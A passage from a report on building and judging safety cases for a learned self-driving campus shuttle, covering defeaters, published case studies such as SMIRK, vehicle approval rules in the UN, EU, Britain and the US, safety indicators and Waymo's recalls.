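        - *Evidence:* Tests of the ODD monitor, reviews of near misses, and drills in which staff have to stop the shuttle.
        - *Empty-road record:* No support, because no obstacle ever called for a response from the monitor or the staff.

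The record contributes to three of the five claims, but never to a statement that the shuttle avoids something.

Most of the evidence for Claim 4 has to come from driving among people, which the university should not allow until it has a safety case. The developers can solve this by writing a separate case for each stage of the trial. The case for the quiet campus would claim only that the shuttle is safe enough for slow testing with a safety driver, and could use the simulation and track results as evidence. The claim for driverless service would have a diamond under it, marking it as undeveloped, until the road trials were complete.

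### Defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a stricter way of building such arguments. Developers have to search systematically for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim may be false or its evidence may not support it. They also have to write down side claims, which explain why a step in the argument is valid. In the shuttle's outline, the step from five claims to the top claim needs a side claim that the five cover every important way someone could be hurt.

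That side claim is false for the current outline because none of the five claims mentions passengers, and a standing passenger may fall if the shuttle brakes at 4 m/s². The developers need a sixth claim, supported by a rule that all passengers must sit or by tests of how passengers cope with hard stops.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) divides defeaters into two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater leaves the claim open but breaks its connection with the evidence. The argument that the shuttle is safe because it passed on empty roads has an undercutting defeater:

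- **Claim:** The shuttle will not hit pedestrians.
    - **Evidence:** It drove 10,000 km without a collision.
        - **Defeater:** No pedestrian was ever in its path, so a shuttle that ignored pedestrians would have the same record.
            - **Attempted reply:** It also braked correctly at hundreds of scheduled stops.
                - **Answer:** Those stops were in the route plan. They show that the brakes work, not that the policy brakes for something unexpected.

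More kilometres on empty roads cannot resolve this defeater. The claim may still be true, but the developers have to withdraw the empty-road record as evidence for it and replace it with data from encounters with obstacles.

A simple ratio expresses the same point:

weight of evidence = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

A ratio far above 1 supports the claim. On empty roads, a shuttle that stops for pedestrians and one that ignores them are equally likely to finish 10,000 km without hitting anyone, so the ratio is 1 and the record is not evidence either way.

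Each of the shuttle's five claims has defeaters of its own, such as these:

| Claim | Possible defeater | What the developers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The camera and lidar may both miss a child in dark clothing at dusk | Test both with a child-sized dummy at dusk, or end the service earlier |
| Planner response | The policy may have avoided the dummies only because it was driving slowly | Measure when braking starts in paired tests at full speed |
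| Safety layer | The staged failures may have been easier to catch than real ones | Use failures that the policy itself produced in simulation |
| Residual risk | Nearly all the encounters may have involved adults at crosswalks | Count each group separately and make no claim about groups with few encounters |
| Monitoring | Remote staff may be too busy to respond to an alarm | Hold unannounced drills, and make the shuttle stop if nobody responds |

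According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the developers must show that a defeater is wrong, reduce the problem it describes, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. Acceptance makes sense for small doubts, such as a slight error in measured walking speeds. Accepting that the shuttle may not detect children at dusk would leave a danger that the developers could remove by changing the timetable.

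### SMIRK, a complete case for a narrow task

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component in a simulated emergency brake. A radar first finds an object less than four seconds from a collision. A neural network then decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network rejects images unlike the training data, which should prevent braking for cones and other harmless objects. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

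The ODD is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, the project took two years, and its safety case covers all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS calls for. A similar case for the shuttle, whose ODD allows 20 pedestrians and several kinds of vehicle, would be far larger.

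An independent team tested the networks on 208,884 simulated images, including children, who were absent from the development data.

| Requirement | Pedestrian network alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Make false detections in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |

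The second network was needed to meet the limit on false detections, but it raised the share of missed pedestrians nearly eighteenfold. Both figures are within their limits, so the trade-off is acceptable under the requirements. The shuttle's developers will face the same trade-off when they set the sensitivity of the safety layer. SMIRK also permanently ignores any object it has rejected. This can work with one object on the road, but a campus shuttle with the same rule could reject a distant child and then never brake for that child.

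Borg and colleagues next tested the whole system. Their list of positions, speeds, angles and types of pedestrian allowed 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios that covered every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. In the other, the car had slowed from 40 km/h to about 11 km/h when it hit the pedestrian.

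Both collisions counted as passes because SMIRK is required to brake when a collision is imminent, even without enough room to stop. The safety case gives good evidence that SMIRK recognises and brakes for simulated pedestrians within its ODD, but not that the car avoids hitting them. A shuttle that passed parked vans at 30 km/h could meet the same requirement and still hit people, which is why the shuttle's requirements also limit its approach speed.

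SMIRK's hazard analysis also relies on a human driver who can brake if the system misses someone, and the shuttle will have no such driver. SMIRK's safety case leaves out crowds, darkness, rain, and people sitting or lying on the road. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### The Quanser car and the SimLingo patterns

Sivakumar wrote a safety case for a reinforcement-learning policy that another team had built, trained and tested. The policy drives a Quanser QCar, a small model car, through an indoor crossroads without traffic lights. Up to three other model cars may be present, some cautious and some aggressive, but there are no pedestrians or other objects.

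The case covers only the AMLAS stages for scope, requirements and deployment. It omits the stages for data, training and independent verification, where a reader would look for evidence about how the policy behaves in situations its developers did not choose. One requirement is a success rate of at least 96% in avoiding collisions. The main evidence is the results of four crossroads scenarios from the original team's paper, which Sivakumar uses both to validate the requirements and to show that the finished system meets them. At 95% confidence, four successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as 47%. The case is useful as a worked example of an argument about interacting vehicles, but it provides little evidence of how often the policy fails.

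Some driving models, including SimLingo, accept instructions in ordinary language. This creates a newer hazard, because a passenger could tell the car to accelerate towards a junction or reverse without looking. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two patterns for this hazard, or argument templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. One supports the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. The templates divide each claim by manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, overtaking or stopping.

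The work identifies questions that developers of a shuttle with a voice interface would need to answer, but it reports no new tests. A template helps developers organise an argument, but filling it in does not make the top claim true. The published case for SimLingo is partial, but its top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in a context that includes the CARLA simulator and randomly behaving pedestrians. SimLingo's frequent collisions with pedestrians on Fail2Drive, which uses the same simulator, are a rebutting defeater for that claim.

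### What robotaxi and truck developers publish

Companies with vehicles on public roads usually publish the framework of their safety case and keep most of the evidence private. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo decides whether a system is ready. Waymo applies its safety methods again before moving to a new environment or operating conditions, then monitors whether performance after release meets the measures it used to approve the system. Under this approach, adding pedestrians to the shuttle's environment would require a new readiness decision, however good the shuttle's record was without them.

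Waymo's later framework has three parts, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). The layered part covers several aspects of safety, including incidents, completed journeys and obedience to traffic rules. The credible part includes a Case Credibility Assessment, which examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence deserve trust. The dynamic part requires Waymo to keep reassessing the case during development and use.

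Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published the first version of its Safety Case Framework in 2021. The framework divides the claim that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. *The missing link* (2021), a paper about safety cases for perception, cites the framework.

These frameworks show that a company has considered more than its crash rate, and other developers can borrow their structure, but outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular vehicle meets its targets. Waymo's published crash data partly allow such a check for its own vehicles. However, they come from vehicles already in service and cannot show what evidence the company had when it approved those vehicles.

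### Criticisms of safety cases

People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence in its favour. Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that searching for defeaters counters this bias, especially if someone builds a counter-case that the system is dangerous. This works only if the search is sincere, and developers with a launch date may list defeaters they already know how to answer. *A Scalable Framework* acknowledges that Assurance 2.0 still has practical difficulties with both defeaters and confirmation bias. The university could give the search to a separate team and judge that team by the serious problems it finds. AMLAS-RL's hidden verification plan follows similar reasoning.

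It is also hard to judge how much confidence a finished case deserves. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method that counts defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. If developers have resolved nine out of ten, the score is 9|10. But every defeater counts equally, so the score would be the same whether the remaining one concerned the colour of a warning light or a failure to detect children. Developers could also improve the score by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve.

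Probability gives a more meaningful measure, but the result depends on the alternative failure rate assumed. Suppose the shuttle completes 300 track encounters without a failure, and the claim is that it fails once in 10,000 encounters. This result is about 20 times as likely under the claim as under a failure rate of once in 100, so it is strong evidence against a very bad policy. If the alternative is once in 1,000, the ratio is only 1.3, so the same tests give almost no evidence against a moderately bad policy.

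Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single attribute or measurement can express confidence in a case. Their method combines the strength of the positive argument, the search for defeaters and a judgement of the remaining doubts. It sets no pass mark, so developers must propose their own thresholds. Their approach seems right for the shuttle, because the developers can measure braking distance and the failure rate per encounter but not whether the hazard list is complete. Multiplying these into one percentage would present a guess as a measurement. The university should still set thresholds for the measurable claims before testing.

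A safety case is less useful to people outside the company when it is kept secret. Sivakumar explains that a full case may reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers, and that its cost discourages researchers from producing open ones. These reasons justify keeping some details private, but not withholding the case from everyone. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose that government bodies or accredited assessors check each case and that a registry store the approved versions. More simply, the university, as a customer, can make access to the full case a condition of the contract and publish the claims, limits and unresolved doubts for the people who walk on the campus.

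The contract should also cover updates. Lee and colleagues warn that an organisation using an AI model may have no control over the supplier's changes to it. If the shuttle's supplier replaced the policy, the safety case would no longer describe the vehicle in service.

A final criticism is that developers often write the safety argument after fixing the design, when it can only defend decisions already made. Loba and colleagues find this practice widespread in the car industry and recommend developing the system and its argument together. They draw on earlier work that describes a preliminary case once the requirements are ready, an interim case after the first design and validation, and an operational case before service begins. They also cite a view that UL 4600 encourages developers to build the product around the safety case, whereas companies can read ISO 26262 as leaving the case until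 just before deployment.

A safety case written late is still better than none. Sivakumar's work on the Quanser car shows that developers can apply parts of AMLAS to a finished system, although the missing stages show the drawbacks of starting late. The shuttle's developers are in a similar position, because they chose its sensors and brakes before anyone planned to put pedestrians on the route. They can still write the new argument before retraining the policy, and change the vehicle if the argument requires it. If the detection claim fails because a single camera misses people in low sun, they should be prepared to fit another sensor, even if that delays the service.

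## Regulatory approval and monitoring after release

Even if the university accepts the safety case, the law can require a public authority to accept it too. European countries approve a vehicle before it enters service. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and relies on investigations and recalls to deal with vehicles that turn out to be dangerous. Some states also require a permit.

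### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States and China.

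As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. This timing matches the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but not the "roughly one month" that UN News gave.

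The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, and must submit it to an audit. The manufacturer must also show that its simulators and other test environments are credible, write a safety case, fit a data recorder and monitor the vehicles after release. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation that commented on the draft, says that regulators can review the management system, evaluate the safety case and run confirmatory tests. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

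This leaves much to the authority's judgement. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, but proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to make the comparison and does not presume that any method is better than another. The shuttle's result at the parked van depends on when the comparison starts, so two authorities could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. According to a British working document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some of the regulation's requirements also have no matching instructions for assessing them.

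In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat end-to-end learned systems, because it is hard to find out why such a system made a decision or to reproduce the decision after an accident. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, so any amendments will take time.

### Approval in the EU and Britain

The 2022 EU regulation used for the shuttle's braking figures also governs the approval of driverless vehicles. It requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users throughout its life (EUR-Lex). National authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management system, check the documents and test the vehicle.

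The EU limits approvals for most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations of each type a year, which would not affect a university with ten shuttles. In March 2026, the European Commission began to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking. EU approval covers the vehicle but not the route, so the member state still decides where the vehicle may operate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a named company is then accountable for how it drives. A service with no responsible person on board, like the shuttle, also needs a licensed operator. Companies commit an offence if they withhold or falsify certain safety information, which matters because an authority can judge only the evidence it receives.

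The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. Until then, a shuttle is therefore more likely to operate under a pilot permit. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help enable wider use of automated driving in Britain.

### Self-certification and permits in the United States

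Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, with no government approval step. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well an automated system drives. A shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written for vehicles with human drivers, and federal law has long capped such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the regulator NHTSA asked in January 2026 which standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. Removing some of those standards could reduce the need for exemptions.

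The global rules do not apply automatically in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into national law, or to explain why it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and safety cases are one of the proposed topics. The public can comment on the topics until July 2027.

The states regulate operation. California requires separate permits for testing and for driverless service, and each permit applies to a specific operational design domain (ODD). Texas has required authorisation for commercial driverless services since 2026, but it relies on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if something fails.

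### Whether adding pedestrians needs fresh approval

| Rules | Fresh approval for the wider ODD? |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, probably as an extension. The safety case covers only the stated ODD, and UN vehicle regulations normally require manufacturers to notify the authority of changes to an approved type |
| EU | Yes. The ODD is part of the approved documents, so the manufacturer must report the change, and the authority decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one |
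| Britain | Yes. An authorisation covers stated locations and circumstances, and a pilot permit covers stated areas and conditions |
| US federal law | No, unless the vehicle has an exemption whose conditions rule out the new ODD |
| California | Yes. The company needs the state's approval to change the ODD in its permit |
| Texas | No separate review of the ODD, but the company's statement must still be true |

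Guidance on the UN rules may address this change more directly. Its draft section on the safety case refers to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports a proposal by WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, to add traffic density and types of dynamic element. Pedestrians would be a new type of dynamic element on the shuttle's route.

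If the campus roads were closed to the public during the first 10,000 km, the shuttle may not have needed approval. Opening the roads could bring it under these rules for the first time, so the university should ask the authority about this before it plans the trial.

### An indicator for the shuttle

A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the vehicle is in service. Lagging indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count events that tend to precede it, such as near misses or late braking. Slow vehicles need these indicators too. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, commissioned by Britain's Department for Transport, specifically covers driverless pods and shuttles that travel at up to 20 mph (32 km/h).

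A European Commission paper tested two leading indicators on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. If one crash and one sample of normal driving were picked at random, distance would rank the normal driving as more dangerous about 12% of the time. Learned planners may be harder to monitor with these indicators, because they can hit an obstacle without a run of near misses beforehand.

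The shuttle's developers could use an indicator tied directly to one of their claims. The expected rate here is invented, and the real one would come from the trials.

| Part | For the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Claim | Braking begins within 0.5 s of a pedestrian in the shuttle's path becoming visible |
| Indicator | Late starts to braking per 1,000 pedestrian encounters |
| Expected value | 1 |
| Threshold | 4 in any block of 1,000 encounters |
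| Action | The operator immediately limits the shuttle to 15 km/h on the whole route. If the late starts have a common condition, such as dusk, the operator removes it from the ODD. Full speed returns only after a corrected version has passed its tests |

At 15 km/h the shuttle stops within 8.4 m even if it starts braking one second late, so it would avoid a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead.

If the true rate is still one in 1,000, about 2% of blocks will trigger the limit by chance. If the rate has risen to five in 1,000, about 74% of blocks will trigger it. A lower threshold would detect the change more often but would also slow the shuttle more often when the rate has not risen.

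The indicator is slow for a single vehicle. At the mileage and encounter rate assumed for the road tests, one shuttle has 18 encounters a day. At the higher rate of late starts, the fourth would come after about six weeks, compared with four or five days for a fleet of ten. The operator therefore also needs rules for single events, such as stopping the service if the shuttle touches anyone.

The operator may also miss the worst failures if it uses the shuttle's own detector to count encounters, because the count will leave out any pedestrian the detector never detects. The operator should run a more powerful detector over the recordings afterwards, have people check a sample, and trace each pedestrian back to the first frame in which they were visible.

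### What companies must report

According to Consumer Reports, the draft UN rules would require companies to notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends. In the United States, companies have had to report certain crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, since 2021. In 2026, NHTSA asked to reinstate its reporting requirements for three years, in a form designed to reduce the burden on companies.

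Consumer Reports wants companies to disclose the distance driven and to state in each crash report whether the vehicle had left its ODD and whether remote staff were involved. These additions would make the crash counts far more useful, but the counts would still omit dangerous driving that ends without a crash, which is how one of the most serious recent faults first appeared.

### Gates, chains and school buses

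In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier, after robotaxis hit objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused an injury. The failed assumption was apparently that a system able to avoid cars and people would also avoid a thin barrier with open road visible behind it. Before filing the recall, Waymo had updated the software to make these collisions less likely, so the cars needed no further repair.

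The second case was harder to fix. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and late November. At least five came after Waymo had told the school district that it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to suspend service during student pickup and drop-off, but Waymo declined. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to change how the software responded to stopped school buses. It had already finished installing the update on 17 November, but the district recorded more violations in December and January.

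The Atlanta car stopped at first, so it had probably detected the bus. Its mistake was deciding that it could continue. A system that treats a stopped bus like any other stationary vehicle may drive round it once there seems to be room, although the law requires it to wait. The National Transportation Safety Board, which opened its own investigation in January 2026, found a different failure in one of the Austin cases. The car had stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active, and the assistant wrongly answered no, so a fix to the driving software alone could not have prevented the failure.

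Waymo has only a weak reason to refuse a restriction lasting a few hours a day when it knows of a fault that puts children at risk. It could reasonably argue that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, who would take over some trips if it suspended service. An operator with a threshold set in advance would have restricted the ODD without waiting for the district to ask.

The shuttle could have the same fault even if it never meets a school bus. It may stop correctly for one pedestrian, then restart as a second steps out behind the first. Its developers should count unsafe restarts, including those approved by remote staff, as well as late stops.

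### Re-validation after software updates

The UN's existing rules on software updates require manufacturers to assess whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, they need the authority's agreement before installing the update. For a learned policy, this could mean a new review after every retraining.

The Netherlands has proposed a different approach, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would assess the company's procedures for managing data, developing and testing models, controlling changes, and monitoring models in use. They would not need to re-approve the model after each update. This would let companies correct faults sooner, whereas a slow approval process could leave a dangerous version on the road. However, a company with good procedures can still release a faulty update, as the continued school bus violations suggest.

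As a compromise for the shuttle, the authority and the developers could agree in advance on tests and limits for updates within the existing ODD. The developers would rerun the obstacle-free regression tests, the simulated and track encounters, and the cases that prompted the change with each new policy. If it passed, the operator would install it on one shuttle first and keep the old version ready to restore. A new sensor or a wider ODD would always need a full review.

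Developers can also run the new policy in the background while the old one drives, and compare their decisions. This can reveal unexpected differences at little risk, but it is only an open-loop test. Once the new policy takes over, its indicators should start from zero, because the old policy's good record could hide a fault in the new one.

Responsibility for these tests is less clear if the shuttle's builder buys its planner from another company. Britain has raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then avoid repeating some assessments for every vehicle type, but the British paper warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

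### Approval before release or recalls afterwards

Supporters of self-certification argue that regulators cannot predict every failure and that driving on real roads reveals faults that no test plan included. Software recalls are also quick, since a company can update thousands of vehicles remotely. Approval can delay a system that would have prevented injuries, and it can give false reassurance about a planner whose behaviour no authority can determine from its weights.

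But a recall can happen only after someone notices a fault, and for a small operator that may take a long time. Suppose, as before, that someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle once every 1,000 km, and that the shuttle hits 1% of these people. A single shuttle covering 360 km a day would hit its first pedestrian after about nine months on average. Testing the shuttle in 300 realistic encounters on a track would have about a 95% chance of revealing the same fault before anyone was at risk.

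A responsible manufacturer would run those tests under either system, but the systems differ in whether anyone outside the company has to examine the results. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". It suggests that NHTSA could either evaluate the cases itself or require outside experts to do so. Using outside experts would require fewer government specialists, but the experts should not depend on the manufacturer for future work.

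Approval before release is the better system for the shuttle, mainly because the people most at risk are pedestrians who never chose to take part in a trial. The approval should cover a limited ODD, and the regulator should have the power to narrow that ODD quickly if the indicators worsen. California imposed this kind of restriction in November 2026, when it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Where the law requires no approval, the university can still hire an independent assessor with the authority to stop the service.
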